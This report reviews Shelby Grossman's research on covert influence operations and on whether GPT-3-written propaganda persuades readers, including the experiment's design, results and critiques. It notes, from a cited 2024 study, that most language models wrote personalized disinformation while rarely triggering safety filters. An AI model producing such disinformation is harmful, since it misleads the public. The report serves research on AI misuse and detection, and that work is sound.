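# Shelby Grossman's research on how persuasive AI-generated propaganda is

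## Grossman's research on influence operations and her early case about AI

Shelby Grossman is a political scientist who studies covert propaganda, online child safety and the misuse of AI. She teaches at Arizona State University. In debates about AI she is best known for an experiment, published in 2024, that compared articles by an AI system with real Russian and Iranian propaganda. The idea for such a test came out of years spent taking apart influence operations. These are covert or deceptive efforts, often by a state, to shape the opinions of a target audience. In 2021 Grossman and two computer scientists drew on that work to predict what propagandists would do with language models, AI systems that write text in response to text that a user supplies. (The user's text, which tells the model what to write, is the prompt.)

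Grossman's early research was on private market associations in Lagos, Nigeria. She surveyed 1,179 traders in 199 markets to find out when these associations protect trade and when they extort money from their own members. She concluded that they behave best when predatory politicians threaten them, because they then need the traders' support to push back. According to her Stanford University profile, she earned her PhD in government from Harvard in 2016, spent a postdoctoral year at Stanford, taught at the University of Memphis from 2017 to 2019 and turned her research on markets into a book for Cambridge University Press. She then became a research scholar at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms, and also taught and co-edited a journal there.

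Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Grossman, Josh Goldstein and Meredith Startz surveyed urban middle-class Nigerians more than once. People who supported the opposition or used social media were more likely to believe anti-government misinformation. But overall belief in misinformation had no relationship with willingness to take a vaccine several weeks later. This is one study in one setting, but it is a reason to read the rest of this report with caution, because people can believe a false claim and still not act on it.

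The Observatory opened in 2019 and studied subjects ranging from child exploitation to false claims about elections and vaccines. Republicans in Congress and conservative groups accused its researchers of helping the government censor speech, which the researchers denied. Lawsuits and subpoenas followed. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024) reported that the founding director, Alex Stamos, had left in November 2023, that Stanford had not renewed research manager Renée DiResta's contract, and that the remaining staff had heard they should look for other jobs. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, which broke the story, described the eight-person team as winding down and said it would do no more research on elections.

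The Stanford Internet Observatory disputed this in its own statement, writing that the university had not shut it down or dismantled it under outside pressure, that its founding grants would soon run out, and that staff would keep studying misinformation around the 2024 election. According to both accounts, the communication scholar Jeff Hancock took over and the work on child safety would continue. "Closure" is therefore too strong a word, though in 2024 the group lost its leaders and several of its staff, and its money was running short. Grossman has since left Stanford. The Howard Center for Investigative Journalism's *About the Howard Center* lists her as a Professor of Practice who joined the center, part of Arizona State's journalism school, in 2025.

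### Russian propaganda about Syria and foreign posts about Libya

One of Grossman's early subjects at Stanford was the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Senate's intelligence committee asked for an analysis of data it held on pages that Facebook had attributed to the GRU, and DiResta and Grossman wrote the white paper. They found that the GRU had invented think tanks and news outlets, made up authors to write for them, and tried to place the articles on real websites, where readers would have less reason to be suspicious.

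Inside Syria Media Center was one of these outlets. It claimed to collect reports from the ground, but it actually worked to boost President Bashar al-Assad and discredit Western forces and their allies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* reports that the outlet averaged only 0.1 likes per post across 5,367 Facebook posts. But six fake authors also offered its articles to other sites, and the researchers counted 142 web domains that carried them.

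DiResta and Grossman then worked with the political scientist Alexandra Siegel to study why a government with its own spies would pay outsiders to run propaganda. They theorized that outsourcing gives a government plausible deniability and skills that an established agency lacks. They compared the GRU with the Internet Research Agency, a privately owned Russian company whose staff posed as ordinary people online. They focused on Syria because most of the GRU material that Facebook had identified was about it. Their data came from Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and they relied on the platforms' own judgments about who was behind each account. They used a statistical model to sort the text into 25 topics, coded the slant of posts, and counted likes, comments and shares.

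The two organizations worked very differently. The GRU produced long articles in a journalistic style, which suit a general audience. The Internet Research Agency made memes and short messages for particular groups, and these drew more engagement than the GRU's articles did on the same platforms. The gap remained when the researchers added the engagement that GRU articles earned after other websites had reposted them. (Most of the 2,014 English articles were never picked up by anyone.)

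Engagement does not measure persuasion, and some of it may have come from click farms, businesses that sell fake likes. The researchers also could not count people who read a GRU article on a website without reacting to it on social media. The white paper had left open whether the GRU was failing to win a social media audience or wasn't trying very hard. Two organizations writing about one war are also weak evidence for a general theory of outsourcing. The description of the Internet Research Agency as a hired outfit has more support. In *Prigozhin's propaganda team*, Poliakoff and Toepfl later studied 350 CVs that its former employees had posted on Russian job sites, and they also describe a privately run business that worked in line with the Kremlin.

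In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, the commander whose forces held eastern Libya, attacked the capital, Tripoli. To study who was speaking about the attack, Grossman, Jonsson and colleagues (2022) collected 16,662 Facebook posts about it for *Slanted Narratives, Social Media, and Foreign Influence in Libya*. The working-paper version explains that a Facebook feature showed the country where a page's administrators were, which let the researchers sort the posts by origin. More than half came from outside Libya.

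A page's slant correlated with its administrators' location. The clearest examples are in Libya-Analysis' *Journal of Quantitative Description Article Examines Bias in Social Media*, which reports that posts from Turkey leaned toward the government in Tripoli and posts from the United Arab Emirates leaned toward Haftar. But many pages had no slant, and a fairly small number of very partisan pages produced the correlation. An administrator's location is also little evidence of who gives the orders. A Libyan exile running a page from Istanbul would count as foreign here, with or without help from the Turkish state. The study does establish that people abroad supplied much of what Libyans could read on Facebook about a battle for their capital. It did not measure whether the posts changed any Libyan's mind.

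### The 2021 argument about misuse

In August 2021 a large group of researchers, most of them at Stanford, released *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was a prominent example. Antoine Bosselut, Grossman and Ben Newman wrote the report's section on misuse, which they defined as using a model as its makers intended, for instance to write text, but in order to hurt someone. This definition excludes hacking and faults in the model.

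They argued that these models would make harmful content better, cheaper and more personal, and they applied this argument to both harassment and propaganda. Their example of a harassment victim was Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who left public life for months after someone put her face into a pornographic video. The part about propaganda draws heavily on campaigns that Grossman and her colleagues had investigated.

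To deceive people abroad with high-quality text, a state needs writers who know the language, and it often has to hire them in the country it is targeting. Bosselut, Grossman and Newman pointed out that this is a security risk. They did not explain why, but a hired writer can keep emails, work out who is paying, and talk to a reporter. The three expected foundation models to produce text in many languages that readers often could not tell from human writing, so that a state could get fluent copy without revealing the operation to outsiders.

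Grossman had written about this labor market the year before. In *Outsourcing Disinformation* (2020), she and Khadeja Ramali described how governments in the Middle East and elsewhere were hiring marketing firms to run influence operations. In December 2019, Twitter had suspended 88,000 accounts and attributed the network to Smaat, a Saudi firm whose clients also included Dunkin' Donuts. In another case, Facebook removed pages aimed at Libyans that it connected to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the Internet Research Agency. There was some evidence that an Egyptian firm had made the content, which would have given Prigozhin cheap labor and people who understood Libyan politics better. *Stoking Conflicts by Keystroke* (Grossman, Ramali and colleagues, 2020) reported on another operation, run by people with links to the Internet Research Agency, that targeted Libya, Sudan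 and Syria.

The two texts are in some tension, since the 2020 text describes deniability as the main attraction of outsourcing, because a government could blame a rogue agency, while the 2021 text describes outsourcing as a danger to secrecy. Both can be true, because a contractor gives the government somebody to blame but also adds to the number of people who know about the operation. A language model therefore replaces only part of what a firm like Smaat sells. It can produce fluent text, but it doesn't give the government anybody to blame, and how well the text reflects local politics depends on the model's training data and prompt.

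Citing DiResta and colleagues (2018), *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, the three authors noted that one Russian influence operation against Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017. More recently, people in Russia had paid American freelancers between $75 and $200 per article. The authors conceded that GPT-3 made mistakes, but said an operation could hire a few editors to fix its drafts instead of hiring many writers. Training a foundation model from scratch was expensive, though they thought most states could manage it. They also expected the skill required to fall, since a user could steer a model with a few examples, whereas making a convincing fake video then took a skilled editor several hours.

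The $12.2 million budget is hard to reconcile with a price of $75 to $200 an article. It would buy 61,000 articles at $200 each, or more than 160,000 at $75. Unless the operation was publishing on that scale, most of the money probably went on other things, and a model that writes for free would save less than the budget suggests. Grossman and her co-authors claimed only that the cost of each additional piece would fall, which is easier to defend.

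Other experts were less sure that automation would cut costs. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary published six months earlier of a discussion among researchers, reports that some participants thought human labor might still be cheaper, while others thought automation would be far cheaper. They agreed that someone should measure the difference. Cheap writing also does not guarantee readers. Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, examined a 2020 operation with ties to the Internet Research Agency that recruited writers through freelancing platforms. Most of the operation's English posts got fewer than ten reactions.

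The argument about personalization comes almost directly from the research on Syria. The Internet Research Agency wanted Americans to oppose US involvement there. It suggested to Black Lives Matter activists that the United States should attend to the problems of Black communities at home and leave Syria alone, and it repackaged the same message for people who wanted Texas to secede. Each version needed a writer who understood the group, which made the work slow and costly. Bosselut, Grossman and Newman expected a foundation model to do this repackaging at scale. They also expected it to tailor messages to individuals, which would help harassers and extortionists too.

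This seems the strongest part of their case. In the Syria study, content for narrow audiences drew more engagement than general articles, so a tool that makes tailoring easier would help propagandists with the approach that already worked better for them. The Syria data could not show how such a tool would affect beliefs, as opposed to clicks.

The authors then considered investigators, who at the time caught many operations by looking for copied material. Fake profiles often used photos stolen from dating sites, and a reverse image search would find the source. Fake news sites often plagiarized, and an investigator could look for the original by pasting a sentence into a search engine. Grossman had seen this with Inside Syria Media Center, which sometimes copied text from Syrian and Iranian state media. A language model writes new sentences each time, so a search finds no earlier original.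 Similarly, fairly unsophisticated campaigns had already switched from stolen photos to AI-generated faces.

Yet the authors also thought that foundation models would make good detectors. Text from a model carries statistical traces, and earlier research had shown that a model can learn to spot them. Detectors at the time needed retraining whenever propagandists changed their methods, whereas a foundation model might adapt after a few corrections by a human moderator. It might also learn to combine what harmful content looks like with how it spreads, since false stories tend to move through social networks faster than true ones.

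They saw two dangers in this. First, any detector will sometimes flag an honest person's writing as harmful. Adaptable models should make systematic errors easier to correct, but the authors expected platforms to neglect the rare cases and the people affected to have a hard time getting a remedy. Second, widespread detection could set off an arms race. Most propagandists would have to use a model run by a larger company, which could watch for abuse. An actor with the means to build its own model would escape such checks, leaving social media platforms to do the filtering. The authors took some comfort from the platforms' wealth, but added that an attacker may not need the largest model, only one that can produce variations quickly enough to slip past the filter.

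### How the forecasts have fared

Two months after the report came out, Grossman took part in a workshop of 30 disinformation researchers, machine learning experts and policy analysts. OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Internet Observatory organized it. The workshop contributed to a 2023 report on automated influence operations, which Grossman did not co-author. In *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a summary of the 2023 report, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues reached conclusions about cost and personalization similar to those of 2021. They too expected AI text to be harder to discover because propagandists would no longer need to copy and paste. They also set out four conditions for success: a suitable model exists, the propagandist can get access to it, the text reaches people, and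 it affects somebody. The 2021 argument was mostly about the first two. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests for language models, cites the misuse section among its reasons for testing whether models can write disinformation, but notes that a campaign needs both convincing content and a network to spread it.

The forecast about cost has held up and may have been too cautious. Bosselut, Grossman and Newman had worried about states that could afford to train a large model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested whether small language models could steadily produce propaganda in the voice of a consistent persona, and concluded that strong propaganda capabilities are becoming available to small organizations and even individuals with ordinary hardware. If so, the group that no AI company can monitor is much larger than the 2021 argument assumed.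 However, this was a feasibility study, and it didn't measure how many people run such operations or how much money they save.

*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) provides similar evidence about personalization. Researchers asked language models to write up six disinformation narratives for particular target groups, and most of the models did it well. Most requests did not trigger the models' safety filters, and asking for a personalized version triggered them even less often. Another language model graded how well each text fitted its group, and the researchers checked a sample of the grades against human judgments. The study confirms that models can personalize disinformation but leaves open whether this benefits propagandists, since a text can fit its audience and still fail to convince anyone.

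The same experiment partly supports the optimism about detection. The generated texts were highly detectable, and personalization lowered the detection rate only slightly. But the experiment used 2024 models, and language models have improved a great deal since. A laboratory test also cannot settle the predictions about false positives and an arms race, which depend on how platforms use detectors on millions of real posts and how propagandists respond.

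The rest of the argument depends on the quality of the text, because cheap, well-targeted text is of little use to a propagandist if it doesn't persuade. In 2021, the evidence of quality was mainly that readers had trouble telling AI text from human writing. This didn't show whether AI text could change what readers believed, which Grossman and four colleagues later tested with GPT-3.

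## The experiment comparing GPT-3 articles with real propaganda

In December 2021, Grossman and four co-authors surveyed US adults to test whether propaganda written by GPT-3 could change what readers say they believe. The co-authors were Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University, Jason Chao, a master's student in computer science at Stanford, Alex Stamos, and the Stanford political scientist Michael Tomz. Earlier studies had tested whether people find AI-written news credible, or whether politicians answer AI-written letters. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3's articles with real propaganda and found that GPT-3's were nearly as persuasive.

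### How the experiment worked

For the original propaganda, the researchers used six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words. Journalists or other researchers had traced each one to a covert campaign, probably aligned with the Russian or Iranian state. One claimed that Saudi Arabia would help pay for Donald Trump's wall on the Mexican border, which Washington Monthly's *AI Can Make You Believe Russian Propaganda* (2023) calls demonstrably false.

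For each article the researchers wrote a thesis statement, a one-sentence summary of the claim that the article tries to get across. For the wall article it was "Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall". The other five statements were:

- Most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, not terrorists.
- Sanctions on Iran and Russia have helped the United States control businesses and governments in Europe.
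- The United States faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify striking an air base.
- Western sanctions have caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.
- The United States carried out attacks in Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region.

The researchers describe several of these claims as false or debatable, so agreeing with one is not always a mistake. They also admit that some articles contained more than one point, which made it hard to choose the main one.

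They then had GPT-3 davinci, which is several generations behind the models of 2026, write three articles on each topic, 18 in all. The prompt gave GPT-3 a short excerpt with the original's main point, plus some propaganda on unrelated topics as a guide to style. The researchers threw out drafts that were much shorter or longer than the human-written articles and kept the rest. They chose articles over tweets to give GPT-3 a fairly hard test, since language models at the time tended to get worse as a text got longer.

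Tom Stafford's newsletter review, also titled *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, reprints one of GPT-3's articles about drones and calls it a bit clunky. Within two sentences, the drone article gives the death toll as more than ten people a day, seven a month and four a week, which cannot all be true.

The researchers recruited readers through Lucid, a survey company that uses quotas to make its samples resemble the country in geography and demographics. They turned away people who failed attention checks at the start and dropped anyone who finished in under three minutes, which left 8,221 respondents. These rules were part of the study's preregistration, a plan that researchers file before collecting data to state what they will measure and how they will analyze it. Preregistration makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that looks best. Stafford, who criticizes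 other aspects of the study, praises its rigor because the researchers also recorded where they departed from the plan and shared their articles, data and code. He is 90% sure that he would get the same result if he repeated what they did.

Each respondent first rated four of the six thesis statements without reading anything about those topics. These answers are the control, which shows how many people agree with a claim when they have not just read an article about it. The respondent then read one article on each of the other two topics, one about Syria and one about something else, and rated those thesis statements too. Roughly 5,500 people rated the claim about the wall without reading an article about it, and roughly 2,700 rated it after reading one. Because the groups were random, any large difference in their answers should come from reading the article.

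The same people therefore supplied both the control data and the data on readers, and each respondent gave six answers. Because one person's answers tend to be similar, the researchers accounted for this when calculating standard errors, which indicate how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, wrongly describes three separate groups: one that read only the statements, one that read human propaganda and one that read GPT-3's.

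The researchers mainly measured percent agreement, the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with a thesis statement. They also converted the answers into scores from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"), which showed a similar overall pattern.

Some people who read false claims in an experiment may end up believing them. Stanford's Institutional Review Board, which approves research on human subjects, reviewed the risks to respondents, and a separate ethics board for AI research reviewed the risks to society. Respondents gave informed consent, and after the survey the researchers told them that the articles came from propaganda sources and might have contained false information. This warning was fairly general, so someone who had read that Saudi Arabia would help fund the wall would learn that the claim was suspect, but not necessarily that it was false.

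Grossman and her coauthors argued that propagandists probably already knew what language models could do, since they have a history of adopting new technology quickly. They concluded that the benefit of measuring the danger to society outweighed the small risk of giving propagandists ideas. This seems right for GPT-3, which was already public and has since been surpassed by better models.

### How many readers agreed

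Averaged over the six topics, 24.4% of respondents who read no article agreed with the thesis statements, compared with 47.4% of those who read original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article. The human-written articles raised agreement by 23.0 percentage points, and GPT-3's raised it by 19.1, or 83% as much.

About a quarter of respondents agreed with the claims without having read anything, so the articles raised agreement by less than 25 percentage points. Washington Monthly did not subtract this baseline when it reported that the real propaganda had persuaded about half of the respondents.

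The researchers also tried several ways in which a person could help GPT-3:

| What respondents read | Percent agreement | Points above control | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, without the 2 articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 | 92% |
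| GPT-3 with edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, best of three per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 | 123% |

Most of GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the original on the same topic, but one of the three about Syrian oil and two of the three about the wall were significantly less persuasive. A propagandist who published one of the three wall articles at random would probably have chosen a weak one.

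The obvious remedy is curation, in which a person chooses which AI-written articles to use. To simulate it, someone read all 18 articles and removed two in which neither the title nor the text made the claim in the thesis statement. Agreement rose to 45.6%, and the difference from the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. If every article counted equally in these averages, agreement for the two removed articles was about 27%, barely above the control.

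In the policy brief *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, which has the same title as the journal article, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) attribute GPT-3's shortfall to these two articles. This is a little generous to GPT-3, because dropping them closed only 2.1 points of the 3.9-point gap. The other 1.8 points may be chance or a real difference that the study was too small to confirm.

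The researchers also tested what a fluent English speaker could produce with GPT-3. The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, perhaps because the writers were not native speakers, so the researchers cleaned up the sample articles in the prompt. They also replaced the excerpt from the original with their own thesis statement. Without any rewriting, the articles that GPT-3 produced from these edited prompts reached 46.4%, again not significantly different from the original propaganda.

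When the researchers split the sample by demographics, party and ideology, news consumption, and time spent on social media, they found no large differences in how much either kind of propaganda persuaded people. They concluded that AI propaganda could work on a wide range of Americans.

The choice of topics may have contributed to these results. Goldstein told Stanford HAI that the study dealt with foreign policy, where people may know little and may not have made up their minds, and that AI propaganda might change opinions less on something like which candidate to vote for. Party loyalty has less influence on opinions about who controls an oil field in Syria. The similar effects across parties on these six topics are therefore weak evidence that effects would be similar on topics where the parties' views are already entrenched.

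### Whether the thesis statements favored GPT-3

The researchers noted that their method could have favored GPT-3. They decided what the main point of each original article was, gave GPT-3 a passage that made this point, and then asked readers whether they agreed with it. If the researchers had misread an original article, GPT-3 would have argued for the claim in the survey while the real propagandist had argued for something else, and GPT-3 would have looked more persuasive than it was.

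The wall article shows how this could happen. Its author might have cared more about making Trump look successful, or foolish, than about Saudi money. A reader could come away with that impression of Trump and still not agree that Saudi Arabia had committed to pay. In the survey, this would count as a failure of the original propaganda, even if the article had the effect its author wanted.

In reply, Grossman and her coauthors pointed to four other questions that do not depend on the thesis statements. They had asked respondents whether each article was trustworthy, whether it aimed to report facts or push a viewpoint, whether it was well written, and whether its author's first language was English. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the original propaganda on all four. Grossman and her coauthors concluded that GPT-3's articles could blend in online as well as existing propaganda does.

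The researchers conceded that matching the original propaganda may not be a high bar. Only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy, and 52.4% found it well written. More readers (47.4%) agreed with the thesis statements than found the articles trustworthy, so some must have agreed with a claim without trusting the article that made it.

The reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that GPT-3's articles were not worse in general, so a favorable survey question is less likely to explain the whole result. But a clear and credible text can still persuade people of the wrong thing, and the four ratings don't show whether the survey question tested the right claim. A more direct check would be to have outsiders read the original articles and write the thesis statements, or to ask readers about several claims from each article.

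The objection is strongest against the results with human help. With edited prompts, GPT-3 worked from the same sentence that readers later rated. Agreement rose from 43.5% to 46.4%, possibly because better examples led to better writing, or because the articles stuck more closely to the survey question. The researchers changed both at once, so their figures cannot separate the two explanations. Dropping articles that did not make the claim also favors articles that match the thesis statement. This is less of a problem for a propagandist who knows exactly which claim to spread, since that person would write the thesis statement and want articles that stick to it.

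### What the best-of-three figure means

The most striking number in the study is 52.7% agreement, the only result in which GPT-3 outperformed the human propagandists. The researchers calculated it from the articles generated with edited prompts, counting only the one of three on each topic that had produced the most agreement.

Stafford thinks this result is meaningless. If articles vary in their effect and you discard the weaker ones, he argues, the average of the rest has to go up. He adds that the researchers make little of the comparison and that their main claims do not depend on it. Stanford HAI's article gives it more weight, opening with the claim that AI propaganda beats the human kind "with a bit of prodding". It attributes the nearly 53% to edited prompts and to discarding articles that failed to make the intended point, but does not mention that the researchers had used the survey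 results to pick the best performers.

The best of three articles may score above the average because it is more persuasive, or because its readers happened to be inclined to agree anyway. Because luck can raise a score, whoever picks the treatment with the best result in an experiment will, on average, overestimate how well it will do in future. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call this the winner's curse in *Valuing Winners*. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, note that the same bias can affect clinical trials and rankings of AI models.

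If three articles were equally persuasive and the survey measured each with a standard error of 2.5 points, luck alone would make the highest-scoring one look about 2.1 points better than the average. This assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, in which case the highest of the three is expected to be too high by 3/(2√π), or about 0.846, standard errors.

The standard error of 2.5 points is an estimate that assumes the researchers spread readers evenly over the 42 articles (6 originals, 18 from the first set of prompts and 18 from the edited prompts). The 8,221 respondents read two articles each, which makes 16,442 readings, or about 391 per article. With agreement near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 391), or about 2.5 points.

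The actual gain from picking the best of three was 6.3 points, from 46.4% to 52.7%. Luck can explain at most 2.1 points of this, about a third. That is an upper limit for this standard error because an article that really is better than the others tends to be picked regardless of luck. Subtracting the 2.1 points leaves 50.6%, which is still 3.2 points above the original propaganda. Stafford is right that the selection guarantees a higher average, but the gain is too large to be only noise, so some of GPT-3's articles really were more persuasive than others.

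It is less certain whether the best ones beat the human propagandists, because that depends on how many people read each article. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 4,116 participants for the study's comparison of GPT-3 with human writing, about half of the full sample, but does not give a count per article. If each article had half as many readers, the standard error would be 3.6 points and luck could contribute 3.0. The best articles would then be only 2.3 points ahead of the originals, with a standard error of about 2 points on that lead.

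The comparison also favors GPT-3, because the researchers kept the most successful of its three articles on each topic, while the human propagandists had only one attempt. If the propagandists had also written three articles on each topic and a survey had picked the best, their average would have gone up too. The 52.7% therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 writes better propaganda than people do. It does suggest that GPT-3 makes extra attempts cheap enough for a propagandist to discard most of them, which fits the argument about cost that Grossman and her co-authors had made in 2021.

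How much a real propagandist would gain from curation depends on how they choose articles. Someone who only reads the drafts can remove those that miss the point, which added 2.1 points in this study with the original prompts. (The estimate for luck is the same by coincidence.) The experiment doesn't show whether a reader could also tell which of three on-topic articles would persuade the most people. The 52.7% figure assumes perfect knowledge of the survey results.

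A propagandist who can test articles on an audience could do better than one who relies on judgment. Grossman and her coauthors mention crowdsourcing as one way to choose. In Washington Monthly, Stamos described how a political campaign could do something similar by having AI write 1,000 ads and testing them on many different audiences. With a few hundred test readers per article, as in this experiment, a propagandist might get most of the gain from selection and reach 50% agreement or a little more. With only a handful of test readers, the choice would be close to random, and agreement would stay near the 46.4% that the edited prompts achieved without selection.

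Cross-fitting is a standard way to measure this gain without the winner's curse. Researchers split the respondents in two, use the first half to pick the best article on each topic, and measure agreement only among the second half. They then swap the halves and average the results. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting works best when the options are similar, while the uncorrected figure does better when they differ a lot. Grossman and her co-authors published their data, so anyone could run this test on GPT-3's articles.

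## Whether the result shows that AI propaganda changes minds

Goldstein, Grossman and their colleagues wrote that their estimate may be a lower bound on how persuasive language models can be compared with human propagandists. Models were improving quickly, so newer ones should do at least as well as GPT-3. The experiment also tested the effect of one article, while a real campaign can show people many. AI lets a propagandist cheaply tell the same story in many styles, so the articles seem to come from different writers. The propagandist can spend the savings on fake accounts and on news sites that hide their links to a state.

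Stafford praises the study's rigor but denies that it shows persuasion. He argues that someone with no strong view might agree with a claim only because they had just read it in an article. He also doubts that people clicking through an online survey would bet money on their answers or change their vote.

He draws on Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who thinks people wildly exaggerate what propaganda has achieved. According to Mercier, propaganda encourages people to say what they already believe, helps them coordinate, and signals which beliefs the government will accept, but he sees no good evidence that it has ever persuaded anyone.

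The lower-bound claim compares AI with human propagandists, whereas Stafford doubts that either kind of propaganda changes beliefs. Both could be right if AI can match human propaganda and neither has much effect. Stafford's doubt does conflict, however, with Goldstein and his co-authors' description of both kinds of article as "highly persuasive".

Whether propaganda changes minds also affects how dangerous the AI articles are. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging misuse by marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what people could already do without it. An AI article that is nearly as persuasive as existing propaganda adds little risk by itself. The extra risk has to come from propaganda becoming cheaper or more plentiful, and that risk is small if propaganda rarely persuades anyone.

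### Agreement, belief and demand effects

Survey respondents may give the answers they think the researchers expect, even if their beliefs haven't changed. This is called a demand effect. The experiment's control group cannot rule it out, because people in that group read nothing and so had no hint of which answers the researchers expected.

Even the finding that GPT-3 nearly matched the propagandists depends on how much of the increase in agreement was real. GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 points, which is 83% of the original propaganda's 23.0. A demand effect that raised agreement equally after both kinds of article would leave the 3.9-point gap unchanged, but removing it would lower the ratio. If 10 points of each increase were a demand effect, the real effects would be 9.1 and 13.0 points, and GPT-3 would be only 70% as persuasive as the original propaganda. If it were 15 points,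 GPT-3 would be about half as persuasive.

The two GPT-3 articles that didn't make the intended claim barely raised agreement with it, so a slanted article on the right topic was not enough. Readers apparently had to see the claim itself. But Stafford's explanation would account for this as well as persuasion would.

Stafford's objection also fails to distinguish between two kinds of respondent. Some give the answer that the researchers seem to want without believing it, which is a demand effect. Others know nothing about Syrian oil fields and believe the article. That is not a demand effect, because they have changed their minds, if only slightly. Visitors to a fake news site could do the same.

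A better comparison group would read only the claim, such as one sentence reporting that a website says Saudi Arabia will help pay for the wall. If this group agreed as often as people who read the whole article, the rest of the article would have added nothing. To find out who agrees only to please them, researchers could ask about the claims a week later in a survey that looks unrelated, or tell some readers that they expect the article to fail to persuade.

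*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants discussed a British policy issue with a chatbot. Some first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. Disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. If participants had been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect), a card that spelled out this answer should have increased agreement. But a warning can also put people on their guard, which could hide a demand effect.

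The closest follow-up using articles is *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues. They studied DCWeekly, a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied stories from other sites, largely The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after, and surveyed 880 American adults.

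Both sets of articles substantially increased agreement with their main claims. The older articles increased it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and respondents found the website equally credible in both periods. This supports the comparison between AI and human propaganda, and it does so with AI articles that a real campaign had published. It does not answer Stafford's objection, though, because the survey asked respondents how far they agreed "with the author of the piece", which made the expected answer even more obvious than in the GPT-3 study.

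### Whether the effect lasts or changes behavior

Goldstein and his co-authors measured agreement right after people read the articles, and the warning they gave at the end of the survey would have made any later measurement hard to interpret. The best evidence on how long AI persuasion lasts comes from conversations with chatbots, which, unlike articles, can respond to a person's objections.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI models and people, including champion debaters, argue for positions on British policy issues, then asked 2,782 of the participants about their views again five to ten months later. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9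 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

They argue that a demand effect could hardly last for months. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that remained were not a demand effect. The other 11 points may be beliefs that faded or answers that people never believed, and the follow-up doesn't show which. As a rough guide, if the effect of GPT-3's articles faded at the same rate, fewer than 3 of the 19.1 points would remain.

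Some of these beliefs are also easy to undo. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models instructed to promote the theory substantially increased belief in it, but a later correction reversed the effect. Promoting the theory also had little influence on the mock social media posts participants wrote. This looks like the weak commitment Stafford suspected.

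Other experiments found that AI can change what people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

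Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used real petitions that required a name and email address to sign. Talking to an AI model made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other. But the models and prompts that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically significant.

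This makes it hard to draw conclusions about behavior from the GPT-3 study, since a change in agreement may be a poor predictor of what readers would do. The effect on petition signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, which is close to what Mercier thinks propaganda does. But the effect on opinions was concentrated among people who did not support it, so AI can persuade the unconvinced, at least in conversation.

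### From foreign policy to elections

Goldstein doubted that the results would carry over to elections. In the same Stanford HAI article, Tomz pointed out that small effects can still matter in a close vote.

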